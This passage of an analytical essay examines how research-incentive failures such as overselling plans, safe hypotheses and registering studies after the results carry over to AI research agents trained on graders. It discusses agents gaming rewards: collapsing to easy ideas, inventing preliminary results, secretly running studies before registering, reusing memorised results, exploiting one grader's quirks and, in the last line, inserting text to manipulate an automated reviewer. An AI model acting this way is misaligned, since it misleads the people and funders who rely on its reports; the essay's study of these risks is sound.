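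In posts, Bergstrom makes this point about funders and individual scientists, and suggests that scientists might take more risks if their wages did not depend on luck. However, it is hard to distinguish an unlucky scientist from one who did not work very hard, so fully insuring scientists against bad luck would weaken their incentive to work. The central problem in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2023) is how a scientific community can reward discoveries in a way that encourages effort and risk while protecting researchers' livelihoods.

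Registered Reports provide some of this insurance. Once a journal has promised to publish a study, the authors don't lose the paper if the result is disappointing, and the Stage 2 check makes it harder for them to neglect the work and blame bad luck. The high share of Registered Reports that fail to confirm their first hypothesis fits this argument, though less selective reporting could also explain it.

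In an earlier paper, Gross and Bergstrom predict that Registered Reports will encourage caution, for the same reason that grant review does. Both effects can be real because they concern different studies. When the question is open, reviewers are likely to approve the plan, and the guarantee of publication removes the author's fear of a null result. But a researcher testing a contrarian claim gets that guarantee only if reviewers who think the claim is false approve the plan.

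The earlier paper cites a survey of researchers who had received rapid grants for work on COVID-19. Of these, 78% said that with steady funding and no constraints on its use, they would change their research direction "a lot", and 44% said they would pursue hypotheses that others think unlikely. The answers are hypothetical, and the group may be unusually adventurous.

A research agent rewarded only for its plan gets the same reward whether or not the study succeeds, and it has no salary to protect. It therefore lacks a human researcher's reason to avoid studies that might fail. Whether it proposes safe ideas will depend mostly on which plans the grader scores highly and how the training works.

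### Safe ideas under a reward for results

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding results did not steer a model away from safe ideas, which suggests that scoring plans is not their main cause. The researchers built a system that turned the model's ideas into code, ran the experiments and used the results as the reward. The two tasks were to improve the training of a small language model within a fixed 25 minutes and to improve a method for training a model to solve mathematical problems.

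Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on each task with GRPO, the algorithm Goel and colleagues used. The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 on the first task and from 0.253 to 0.343 on the second. The best reward in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend on either task. They point out that a single breakthrough is more useful for scientific discovery than many safe ideas with a good average.

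On the first task, the model increasingly proposed the same two simple ideas. One replaced a standard method of rescaling signals inside the network with another. The other averaged the network's weights over several stages of training. These two made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 by the end. The model also reasoned for less time before answering. Ideas that followed longer reasoning had more often failed to run, which may have taught it to favour simple ones.

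The reward strongly favours this retreat. On the first task, a successful run earned 1 divided by the validation loss (a measure of the trained network's prediction error), and a failed run earned zero. The unmodified code had a loss of 3.255, so an idea that changed nothing would earn 0.307. The best idea from a stronger model in a separate search had a loss of 3.141, which would earn 0.318. An idea that good would have to run successfully more than about 96% of the time to earn more on average than one that changed nothing and always ran.

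The average could have risen without better ideas. If every successful run had only matched the unmodified code, a rise from 0.194 to 0.246 would mean that the share of ideas that ran had grown from 63% to 80%. The reward strongly favoured ideas that were easy to carry out, whether or not they were likely to lead to an improvement.

A reward for results does not always have this effect. Si and colleagues also used the results to guide a search, showing stronger models earlier ideas and their scores without changing the models' weights. The search reserved part of each round for ideas that differed from previous ones. It cut the time needed to train the small language model to a set standard from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, and raised accuracy on the mathematical task from 48.0% to 69.4%. But two of the three models stopped improving early, and the best human solution trained the language model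 to the same standard in 2.1 minutes.

The researchers tried to prevent the collapse during training by showing the model earlier ideas, rewarding length and penalising similarity. They stopped because none of these produced clear gains in the early rounds. A smaller penalty for failed runs might help, though it would give the model less reason to propose ideas that work.

Training on plan scores does not create this pressure, because a plan that would fail in practice does not automatically score zero. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, a model of the same size and family moved in the opposite direction, towards plans that experts found needlessly complicated. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used very different tasks, but it suggests that a plan score may be less likely to push an agent towards easy studies and more likely to let it propose studies that are too difficult.

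### Judges trained on citations

A plan score can also favour familiar ideas if the grader has learned what the scientific community already rewards. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to predict which of two papers had received more citations, given their titles and abstracts. They used 720,341 pairs, matched by field and publication date. The best judge was right on 82.7% of test pairs, slightly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking at 81.6%.

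They then used a smaller judge to train models that propose research ideas. For each existing paper, the model suggested several follow-up ideas and the judge compared every pair. Each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Three other language models voted on whether the ideas had more potential impact than the untrained model's. The larger of the two trained models won 81.5% of the time.

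Learning from citations explains only part of this success. When the researchers used the same small model as a judge without training it on citations, the win rate was still 73.0%. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that votes by language models may not reflect the ideas' real impact.

The judge had learned more than which topics are popular. It still outperformed the untrained version when both papers in a pair were on similar topics, or came from the same researcher at about the same time. Training also made it better at predicting peer review scores and online attention. These abilities are useful in a judge, but they suggest that it measures how well a paper will be received, which is not the same as how much the field will learn from it.

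Citations are a particularly poor guide to very novel work. Ke and colleagues cite research showing that novel papers are less likely to be highly cited in the first few years but more likely to be in the long run, so a judge trained on early citation counts would tend to underrate them. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers receive little attention at first, and suggest modelling how citations change over time. They also list recognizing distinctive and diverse ideas better as future work.

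Such a judge might also reward bold claims. People cite papers after seeing the results, and a surprising result that holds up can attract a lot of attention. A published paper usually has some support for its surprising claim. A proposal makes the same claim before testing it, and a judge trained on published abstracts may not allow enough for the difference. This reward is likely to produce ideas that sound exciting and fit current interests but can easily be wrong.

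### The habits agents start with

Training starts from an uneven mixture of ideas. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared the ideas in 11,683 published papers with those of nine language models. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it and asked the models to propose a new idea based on them. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine models, then sorted all the ideas by motivation and method.

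| Type of idea | Human papers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by a need to connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Main method is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

The published papers were spread much more evenly across other kinds of contribution, such as explaining a result, measuring something or finding a risk. Combining two existing approaches can be excellent research, and isn't necessarily easy or likely to succeed. But reviewers are familiar with such proposals and readily understand them, and a model can produce one from almost any set of papers.

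The experiment probably exaggerates the difference. The models were prompted to look for gaps across the papers, which encourages ideas that connect those papers, while the human researchers had no such instruction. The human ideas had also passed peer review, whereas the models' ideas were unfiltered.

None of these models had been trained on plan scores for the study, so such training cannot explain the habit. A reward for plans could strengthen it, however, much as the reward for results turned two common ideas into nearly the only ones. This would be hard to notice from individual scores, because each idea could look reasonable to a grader even if the agent had proposed much the same kind of study hundreds of times. The model that sorted the ideas also checked for superficial combinations, and it flagged about 1% or fewer of the ideas from most of the models.

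## Can a study be run first and registered afterwards?

Running the test first is the surest way to propose a hypothesis that will pass it. Researchers can do this and still register the plan afterwards, because a registry records when they submitted the plan but not when they collected the data. Nobody knows how often they do it. A research agent rewarded only for its plans has little reason to run studies secretly, but its training data may include the result, and no record of its experiments would show that.

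### PARKing, pilot work and existing data

Yamada's *How to Crack Pre-registration* (2018) introduced the term PARKing for preregistering after the results are known. A researcher finishes an experiment, sometimes after repeating it until it gives the desired result, and writes an introduction and hypothesis to fit. She then registers these as the plan for a future study and later reports the old data as its outcome, so readers believe she predicted the result.

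Registration gives limited protection against a determined researcher. Ikeda, Xu and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Questionable research practices following pre-registration*, where they used eight questionable practices to obtain statistical support for an ad hoc hypothesis despite preregistration. Xiao's glossary entry *PARKing*, which draws on that paper, classes preregistering after the results are known as a questionable research practice or even scientific misconduct.

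Plenty of honest research also starts with data. In a pilot study, researchers test a procedure on a few participants to see whether it works and how much the measurements vary. They report it as a pilot and collect new data for the main test. This becomes dishonest when researchers decide whether to call a study a pilot based on its results. Replication Index, a blog about research credibility, describes how researchers may abandon an unpromising study and later call it pilot work, while giving more weight to studies that went well.

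Researchers can also register an analysis of existing data, such as hospital records or an old survey. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz quotes a definition of preregistration that requires the plan to be "demonstrably created without access to the data". A plan to analyze existing data can meet this definition if the researchers have not yet seen the data. If they have seen some, they can say so, and readers can judge how much that matters.

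### What reusing the data does

Suppose a laboratory privately tests 20 hypotheses, each on separate data at the 5% significance level, and all 20 are false. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

If the laboratory registers a hypothesis that passed and reports the same data, the "prediction" is certain to come true. If it collects new data instead, the false hypothesis has only a 5% chance of passing again. The overall chance of a false confirmation is then about 3% instead of 64%.

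Private tests can be a good way to choose what to study. The harm comes from using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to confirm it. Suppose one of the 20 hypotheses is true and each test has 80% power. On average, 0.8 true hypotheses and 0.95 false ones pass the private tests. If the laboratory registers all of these and reports the old data, 54% of its confirmations are false. If it tests them again on new data, about 7% are false.

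Maziarz argues that researchers can still shop for a design before collecting new data, which he calls pre-hacking. Journals favour results that differ from earlier ones, and many results depend on small choices of design and analysis, so researchers have a reason to register whichever variation seems likely to give a different answer from the published literature. The literature can fill up with conflicting findings even if each study is honest. Private pilot runs would make such variations easier to find.

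Researchers can reach the same 64% without running anything early, by registering many nearly identical experiments, running them all and reporting only the successes. Yamada calls this overissuing. Every registration date is genuine, and a reviewer who sees one registration has no reason to suspect that 19 others exist.

### How often it happens

There seems to be no reliable estimate of how common PARKing is. Spector, in *PARKing Is Another Questionable Research Practice*, suspects that it occurs because other questionable practices are widespread, but gives no figures. Many researchers now have the opportunity, since about 62% of 288 psychologists in *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research* had preregistered at least one study.

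*A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* found that 82% of researchers who preregister agreed it had helped them avoid questionable practices, compared with their other work. This is some evidence that most people use preregistration in good faith. But those who answer a survey about it are probably keener on it than most, and someone who had registered a finished study would have little reason to admit it.

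Clinical trials provide firmer numbers on the related problem of late registration, because registries record when a trial began and anyone can compare that with the registration date. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* examined 362 trials published in gastroenterology and hepatology journals between 2017 and 2021. Researchers had registered 312 of them, but 63 of those (20.2%) only after the trial had started.

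Known results probably have little influence on most late registrations. *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* checked 188 COVID-19 trials and classed 39 as registered late. Researchers had registered 16 of these within 30 days of the start, 12 later but before the end, and 11 after the trial was over. Data collection had certainly finished before registration in only those last 11. Another 12 trials had no registration, and 28 remained unresolved, often because the publication and the registry gave different start dates.

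Late registration may often reflect inexperience or a lack of support staff. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* found that trials with more participants, more authors and a declared funding source were more likely to be registered on time. A late registration with honest dates isn't PARKing, because any reader can see that it was late.

A registered start date that someone later changes is more suspicious. *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered* checked old versions of the registry entries for 11,908 trials. In 235 (2.0%), the entry originally gave a start date before registration, but five years later it gave one after registration. The researchers had expected more than 5%. In 158 of the 235, someone had changed the date after the trial was complete. Some of these changes may be honest corrections,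 for example if recruitment began later than planned.

Even this method works only if the first entry was truthful. If a researcher gives a false start date from the beginning, there is no earlier version to compare it with. The 2.0% is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for deliberate deception. Trials are also easier to check than most research because hospitals keep their own dated patient records, whereas a psychologist who keeps data in a spreadsheet may be the only person who knows when it arrived.

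*Campbell’s Law Explains the Replication Crisis* predicts that some registration after the fact will be outright fraud, which is easy to conceal, but that other forms will be more common. For example, a researcher might look at the first half of the data, find it encouraging, and register the plan before collecting the rest. She might not think of this as cheating, and so might not report it in a survey about fraud.

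### How Registered Reports guard against it

Researchers who submit a Registered Report usually have to declare whether any of the data already exist. This cannot stop someone who is willing to lie, but it makes lying riskier. Yamada argues that PARKing is tempting because it differs little from ordinary practice and carries less risk than inventing data. A researcher who has already written up a questionnaire survey needs only to register the introduction and methods. If she must sign a declaration, she also has to make a false statement that could later be used against her.

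Journals may also ask for raw data dated after they accepted the plan. Yamada points out that a researcher can change a computer's clock before saving the files or rebuild the spreadsheet after registering. Dates are more convincing when they come from a system the researcher does not control, such as a hospital laboratory's records.

Peer Community In Registered Reports, a platform that reviews these studies independently of journals, grades each plan by how well the authors can rule out bias from existing data.

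| Level | State of the data at submission |
|---|---|
| 6 | None of the data exist |
| 5 | The data exist, but the authors cannot access them |
| 4 | The authors could access the data but certify that they have not |
| 3 | The authors have obtained the data but certify that they have not looked at them |
| 2 | The authors have seen some of the data, but not the key variables |
| 1 | The authors have seen the key variables but have not run the planned analyses |

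At the two lowest levels, authors must take extra precautions, such as using a stricter significance threshold. A plan is ineligible if they have already run the planned analyses on the data. The scale gives researchers with existing data an honest way to take part, and lets readers see how much trust each study requires. It does not catch determined cheats, who would claim level 6. Typically, only level 5 depends on someone other than the authors, an outside gatekeeper who holds the data.

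Peer review is another safeguard, because reviewers often change the design before they approve it, and secretly collected data will not fit the new version. If reviewers ask for a different control group, the authors have to run the study again, and the error rate returns to 5%.

Some changes that reviewers request leave the old data usable. Suppose researchers secretly tested a false hypothesis with 44 people per group and got a significant result, and reviewers ask for 85. The researchers can keep the old data and add 41 new people per group. The combined result will still be significant about 35% of the time, seven times the rate for a fresh study. If reviewers ask only for one more statistical analysis, the researchers need no new participants. Yamada thinks that strict review reduces PARKing somewhat, but that researchers can get around such review by overissuing or choosing journals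 with weak review.

### What an agent would gain

An agent rewarded only for its plan gets nothing extra if its prediction is confirmed, but running the study early could still raise its score. The run might reveal that a dataset doesn't exist or that the agent expected too large an effect. The agent could then write a more accurate plan, which would be more useful and also score higher. The early run becomes a problem when the agent uses it to choose its prediction and hides this from the reader.

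An agent rewarded for its proposals could gain as much by inventing preliminary results as by running the study first. Inventing them takes less work, and a grader who reads only the text may not notice the difference. Gu and colleagues tried to penalise this shortcut, among others. The model that Goel and colleagues trained never ran a study, so it could not have done PARKing (preregistering after the results are known) in the usual sense.

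If someone also checks that the agent carried out the plan faithfully, as in a Registered Report, running the study first helps the agent somewhat because it shows that the plan can be completed. The reward still does not depend on the direction of the result. The incentive to run the study first is strongest when results are rewarded later. An agent could then search privately for a hypothesis that works, earn a good score for the plan, and be rewarded again when the result comes out as predicted. Developers would create the same incentive if they rewarded agents for accurately predicting their own results.

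PARKing is also cheaper for agents than for people. Yamada expected it to be easiest for wealthy laboratories, because it means throwing away the experiments that did not work. Si and colleagues built a system that can implement hundreds of a model's ideas and run the experiments in parallel. With Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, more than 90% of the ideas for training a small language model ran successfully. One round of their search for better ideas on this task included 80 ideas. If an agent tested 80 false hypotheses at the 5% level, at least one would pass 98% of the time.

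Si and colleagues openly used these results to guide the search, so this was not PARKing. No study seems to have reported an agent secretly running an experiment and then registering it. Agents could clearly do this with small computational studies, but secretly running a trial on patients would be as hard for an agent as for anyone else.

### Results the model has already read

A language model can give a study's result without running the study if the published paper was in its training data. It could then propose the same study in different words and present the published result as its prediction. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that models will repeat ideas, proofs and research directions from their training data without attribution, even if the researcher using them doesn't intend it.

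The best evidence that AI proposals reuse published work comes from *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), which asked 13 experts to look for plagiarism in 50 AI-generated research documents. Thirty-six were new proposals on topics the experts knew well, and 14 were examples that other researchers had published to show what their systems could do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the new proposals, using code from the earlier study in which reviewers had rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones.

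The experts gave 18 of the documents (36%) one of the two highest similarity ratings. The top rating meant that the proposed method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and the next meant a significant part of it combined two or three earlier methods. Gupta and Pruthi then contacted the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed high similarity in 12 cases (24% of all the documents). They could not verify the other six because they could not reach some authors.

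One document proposed measuring a language model's uncertainty by building a "resonance graph" from its answers. A 2023 paper had used the same approach under a more ordinary name, "weighted adjacency matrix". Its authors confirmed the match. Expert reviewers in the earlier study had missed it, probably because they were asked to rate novelty and feasibility, not to search for a source.

The 24% could be too low, because the experts had limited time and may have missed sources. It could also be too high, because they were told to presume plagiarism and may have been too quick to see it. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the earlier paper lowered the rating by at least two points. The experts did not examine human proposals in the same way, so it is unclear how much worse the AI system was than people are.

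The study also does not show that the copied ideas came from training data. The system that wrote the new proposals first retrieved related papers with a search engine, so it may have copied from those. The experts compared the methods but not the predicted results. A model that reproduces a published method may well also have access to the results of using it, but Gupta and Pruthi did not test this.

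It is unclear whether newer systems plagiarise less. For *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026) had six experts rate proposals from five more elaborate systems. The two best averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty, while a simpler system that criticised and revised its own drafts averaged 2.17. Saraogi and colleagues take this as evidence that better workflows reduce plagiarism, but they did not search for sources the proposals might have copied or repeat the earlier test. Novelty ratings cannot settle the question, because the system Gupta and Pruthi examined had also received high ones. Nobody seems to have repeated the search for sources with current models.

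Some indirect evidence suggests that models don't simply repeat what they have read. Zhong and colleagues gave six models only literature published through 2025 and compared their proposals with papers from 2026. The two models trained before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than the later models, which might have seen those papers in training. If the later models regularly reproduced recent papers, we would expect them to have matched more. But the models differed in many other ways, and the proposals were open-ended, so the result doesn't show what a model would do if a reward favoured correct predictions.

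Asking a model to declare what it already knows would probably not work well. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers, then tested whether models could detect the copying. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both succeeded about 89% of the time when given the source paper alongside the copy. When they had to find the source with a search engine, Claude succeeded 51% of the time and GPT-4o 69%. From memory alone, Claude succeeded 1.3% of the time and GPT-4o 32.7%, though GPT-4o may have done better because it had written the copies. These models could evidently use a paper without being able to name it, though newer models may have improved.

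Later work supports the view that finding the source is the hard part. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, disguised 95 recent papers as 380 proposals and placed each original in a pool of at most 20 papers. Their own checking system caught 367 of the copies and named the right source for 366. When they removed the originals, it rejected only 18 of the same proposals. A version of the filter used in the system Gupta and Pruthi studied caught all 380 but still rejected 359 when the source was gone, so its rejections were poor evidence of copying. Because the pools were so small, these results do not show how well any of the systems would find one source among millions.

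The harm from prior knowledge depends on which data the new study uses. If an agent proposes a known result as its own prediction and someone tests it on new data, the test still has its normal error rate. The agent gets undeserved credit for foresight, but the study can serve as a replication. If the plan uses the same public dataset as the original paper, the agent is in effect reporting old data. Suppose 20 teams had each tested a different false hypothesis on that dataset, and only a team with a significant result had published. A model that read the paper would be proposing a hypothesis already selected for significance in that data, so its confirmation would be as uninformative as the one in the earlier example.

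### What logs and time stamps can prove

A registry's time stamp proves that a plan existed by a certain date. The agent's operator can strengthen this evidence by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the plan's file that will almost certainly change if anyone edits the text. Readers can then confirm that the plan is the original, even if the operator kept it private until the study ended. Neither method shows whether the results already existed by that date.

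Run logs provide some of that missing history. Si and colleagues' system stored the idea, code changes and execution log for each successful experiment. A log would expose a private search through 20 hypotheses only if it also included the 19 that failed and any runs that crashed or that the agent abandoned. The agent must not be able to edit the log, and even a complete log covers only the machines where runs are recorded.

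Controlled computing closes that gap by letting the agent run code only in an environment that a separate operator monitors. The operator can also withhold the test data until the agent has registered its plan, much like level 5 on the scale for Registered Reports. If the isolation works, the agent cannot have tested the hypothesis on those data before registering.

Yamada proposed a similar system for human research, in which a journal would send the registered protocol to an independent laboratory without naming the original researchers. The main obstacle was cost, but a separate agent could run a small computational study on new data much more cheaply. What the first agent had tried in private would then matter less, because none of those results could count as the confirmation.

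None of these records covers what a model learned in training. An agent that remembers a published result can register a plan before its first run, and the log, the hash and the time stamp will all be genuine. A better check is to choose questions whose answers did not exist when the model's training data were collected. Liu and colleagues did this for novelty checks by using papers first posted after March 2026 and language models whose training data ended earlier. Models with later training data would need a new set of papers. A research agent with a search engine could also read the newer papers, so its searches would need to be restricted or logged.

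## Which of the human patterns should be expected in research agents?

Agents trained on plan scores have already shown part of one human pattern, which is writing polished designs that are hard to carry out. Agents could plausibly overstate statistical power too, but nobody has tested for this. Whether they would favour safe hypotheses, or register studies after running them, depends on what else the reward covers. The largest difference from human science is that an agent can write many plans with almost no effort and submit only the one that happens to score best.

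### What drives people, and what holds them back

Career and financial pressures push researchers to oversell their plans. Under current budget plans, only about one in 20 applicants to the ERC's latest call for Starting Grants will receive one, according to ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*, and some of those who miss out may leave academia. An agent has no job to lose and no use for the money, but training still creates pressure to score well because it makes higher-scoring plans more common.

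Human researchers also have reasons not to oversell. Schweiger and colleagues cite studies in which writing one proposal took 25 to 50 days, by the applicants' own estimates, so few people would write one for an idea they thought was hopeless. A researcher who keeps promising too much may get a bad reputation among colleagues and funders. If she wins the grant, she also has to do the study. An agent under regime (a), where nothing happens after the score, faces none of these restraints.

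Human researchers overstate power partly because their budgets are tight. An agent that will never run the study has no budget to fit, so it can promise 400 people per group. That gives the plan plenty of power without exaggerating the effect, though it may make the study impossible to run. The agent has a reason to exaggerate the effect only if the grader also marks down expensive designs, as the guidelines in the experiment by Goel and colleagues did. Delta inflation can also come from honestly relying on papers that overstate effects, and agents read the same papers.

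Scientists choose safe hypotheses because they need a steady supply of publications and because reviewers doubt unusual claims. An agent does not need publications, but developers create a similar pressure if they reward results and give nothing for a failed run. Under that reward, one model fell back on two simple ideas. A grader can also mark down unusual claims as much as a human reviewer would.

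Application forms encourage infeasible designs by requiring timelines and milestones that nobody can know in advance. A rubric can have the same effect on an agent. People eventually stop adding commitments because each one takes time to write and they may have to keep it, but an agent stops only if the developers set a word limit or the grader penalises excess commitments.

PARKing (preregistering after results are known) appeals to people who have already collected the data and gain from a confirmed prediction. An agent scored on its plan alone gains nothing from a confirmed prediction.

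| Pattern | Causes in people | What an agent has instead | Verdict and grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated power | Tight budgets; optimism from published results | A grader that rewards both rigour and low cost; the same published results | Plausible but untested. Graders have accepted empty claims of completeness, but no experiment has tracked claimed power during training. |
| Safe or trivial hypotheses | Need for regular publications; sceptical reviewers | The grader's own expectations; sometimes a zero for every failed run | Dependent on the regime. Observed under a reward for results, but nobody has tested it under plan scores. |
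| Polished but infeasible designs | Forms that demand firm promises; competition for grants | A rubric that rewards detail, and no duty to do the study | Observed in part. Experts found plans needlessly complicated after training, but nobody has counted impossible ones. |
| Registration after the results | Credit for confirmed predictions; data already paid for | No gain from confirmation unless results earn a reward later | Dependent on the regime. There seems to be no reported case in agents. |

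Developers could change these verdicts by changing how they reward agents. Checking that someone had carried out each plan would discourage impossible designs but make easy studies more attractive. Rewarding results as well might make trivial studies less attractive, but it would give agents a reason for PARKing.

### Why intent is not needed

Selection can favour exaggerated assumptions even when no agent exaggerates on purpose.

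Suppose ten agents each guess the size of an effect that is really 0.43. Their guesses are right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the largest guess will typically be about 0.58. The agent that made it needs only about 46 people per group to claim 80% power, so its plan looks the cheapest. If a funder picks that plan, the study will have about 54% power, even though no agent tried to mislead anyone.

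Training can turn such an accident into a habit, even if the model does not know that a grader exists.

Intent still matters for choosing a remedy. Instructing an agent to be honest may help if it knows its assumption is too generous, but will do little if it has learned to assume large effects and has no better estimate to report.

### The best of 100 plans

The writing times that Schweiger and colleagues cite add up to between 100 and 500 days of work for each funded project, given success rates of 10% to 25%. This is a heavy burden, but it also limits how many times each applicant can try. Geraint Rees, a vice-provost at University College London, said of AI agents at a webinar that "the marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero", according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026).

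Plans take little effort to produce, so selection can be much stricter, which widens the gap between score and worth. In the formula S = V + X, suppose that worth (V) and the other influences on the score (X) are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The standard deviation of the score (S) is then $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives an expected distance of 5.015 standard deviations between the highest and lowest of 100 normal draws. By symmetry, the highest lies half that distance above the mean, at about 2.508. For the plan with the best score, this gives

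$$E[S]=2.508\times\sqrt{2}\approx 3.55$$

$$E[V]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\times E[S]=\frac{1}{2}\times 3.55\approx 1.77$$

The winning plan therefore appears to be 3.55 units better than the average plan but is only 1.77 units better, and the other half of its apparent lead is error. With a batch of ten plans, the apparent lead would be 2.18 units, of which 1.09 would be error, so writing more plans increases both the real improvement and the overstatement.

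An improvement of 1.77 units is still worth having, and even a perfect grader would have achieved only 2.51. The problem arises when the winning plan competes with one from a person who wrote only a single plan. Suppose a human's typical plan is worth two units more than an agent's. The agent's highest-scoring plan out of 100 would, on average, score 1.55 units higher than the human's plan but be worth 0.23 units less.

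*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the same formula for dividing the lead between quality and error, and notes that if this were the only problem, true quality would always rise with the score. In its experiments, true quality eventually fell, so either the errors had a different distribution than the formula assumes or something else was also going wrong.

### When errors have heavier tails

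A grader might make huge errors more often than a normal distribution would predict. Suppose one plan in 100 contains something that makes the grader add ten units to its score. A batch of 100 plans has a 63% chance of containing at least one such plan. That plan would almost certainly get the highest score, although its worth would usually be about average.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result about accepting only options that score above a threshold. If scoring errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are fairly common, and worth has a sufficiently lighter tail, then raising the threshold eventually brings the expected worth of the accepted options back to the average. If errors have a light enough tail and worth has no upper limit, expected worth keeps rising with the threshold. These results assume that an option's error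 is independent of its worth, which the researchers think is often false in practice.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when worth has an upper limit and someone picks the top-scoring item from a growing batch. If the scoring errors are normal, the winner's expected worth keeps rising towards the limit. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a somewhat heavier tail, it levels off below the limit. If the tails are very heavy, it rises at first and then falls back to the average.

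Normally distributed errors can also do harm if they are largest for the worst options, because the top-scoring option in a large batch can then be worse than a random choice. This could happen with research plans if graders are especially inconsistent when scoring plans that rest on invented facts.

The evidence from existing graders is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two openly available reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on real answers in several subjects and found few cases where choosing from a larger batch gave a worse answer, all in code generation. But these tasks had checkable answers, and neither study tested graders of research plans. Gui and colleagues also show that good results on a finite batch cannot rule out failures on a larger one. A grader that works well on 32 plans may still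 fail on 1,000, because the smaller batch may not include the rare bad plan that it scores highly.

### More proposals, and more alike

Funders already have to deal with proposals that take little effort to produce. *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* (NIH, 2025) limits each principal investigator to six applications per calendar year, with a few exceptions such as training grants, starting with the 25 September 2025 receipt date. NIH said that large numbers of rapid submissions could unfairly strain its review system, and that it had evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. It expected the limit to affect relatively few people.

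The limit protects reviewers from the extra work, but a researcher can still have an agent write 100 proposals, score them with a language model and submit the best six. NIH also says it will not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original ideas, but it can enforce this only if it detects them.

Applications have risen elsewhere too. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to 12 funders rose by 57% between 2022 and 2025. The increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. The researchers attribute a significant part of the rise to generative AI, but this is an inference from the timing. Other causes can also have large effects. Applications for the ERC's Starting Grants rose by 60% in one year, but the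 ERC had also extended eligibility to people who had just finished their doctorates and to others up to ten years past theirs.

Scores have also become more alike in at least one competition. In the latest round of the Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, about 5% of proposals fell below the 70% quality threshold, compared with about 20% in earlier years. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, argue that because of AI-assisted writing, a proposal's form no longer reflects its scientific substance. Better writing could make scores more accurate, because differences in prose would no longer hide differences in ideas. But if nearly every proposal scores near the top of the scale, small and partly random differences between reviewers will decide which are funded.

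Several studies estimate how many applicants use language models by looking for words that the models use unusually often. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) counted such words in 221,425 abstracts of funded grants. After the release of ChatGPT, their frequency rose by 27% at NIH, 52% at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and 54% at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder. It has recently fallen at NSF and UKRI, perhaps because researchers are using language models less or because newer models use fewer of those words.

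The best evidence on sameness comes from *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which combines about 5,700 confidential proposals from two US universities, including unsuccessful ones, with about 131,000 public records of funded grants. It compares each investigator's proposals with one another, so that differences in ability or style between people do not distort the result.

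Proposals with more signs of language-model use were less distinct from what the same agency had funded the year before. Compared with low use, high use was associated with distinctiveness about five percentile points lower among NSF awards and four points lower among NIH awards. To check whether this reflected only the wording, the researchers had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, and the measured distinctiveness hardly changed. The ideas therefore seem to have been more conventional.

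High use was also associated with a chance of NIH funding about four percentage points higher, but had no detectable association with funding at NSF. NIH grants with high use produced about 5% more publications, but not significantly more highly cited ones. Qian and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Investigators may turn to language models more often when a project is already routine, so the models may not be what makes the projects routine.

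The results were different for companies' applications to the EU's Horizon Europe programme. *LLM-assisted proposal writing in competitive R&D funding* (2026) found signs of language-model use in about 40% of abstracts by the end of 2024. Proposals that relied heavily on generated text received lower scores on average. However, when companies resubmitted the same proposal after starting to use a language model, the study found no sign that the change harmed their scores. The companies that used language models tended to be younger and less innovative, which may explain the lower average.

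These studies provide little evidence that generated text easily fools human reviewers. But the people in them used language models as writing aids, and those models had not been trained on reviewers' scores.

### Fitting one grader

Human applicants get few scores in a career, and these come from changing panels, so applicants can't learn one reviewer's habits in much detail. An agent in training may receive thousands of scores from a single grader, so it can learn to satisfy quirks that other reviewers would not share. This is one way over-optimisation can arise.

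Replacing a weak grader with a stronger one may help less than hoped. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak grader gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as their strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. Larger models trained against the weak grader exploited it in the same way as the smallest. Some of the errors may therefore be common to rubric grading in general.

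An agent might also include text aimed at manipulating an automated reviewer, which would raise the score without improving the study.

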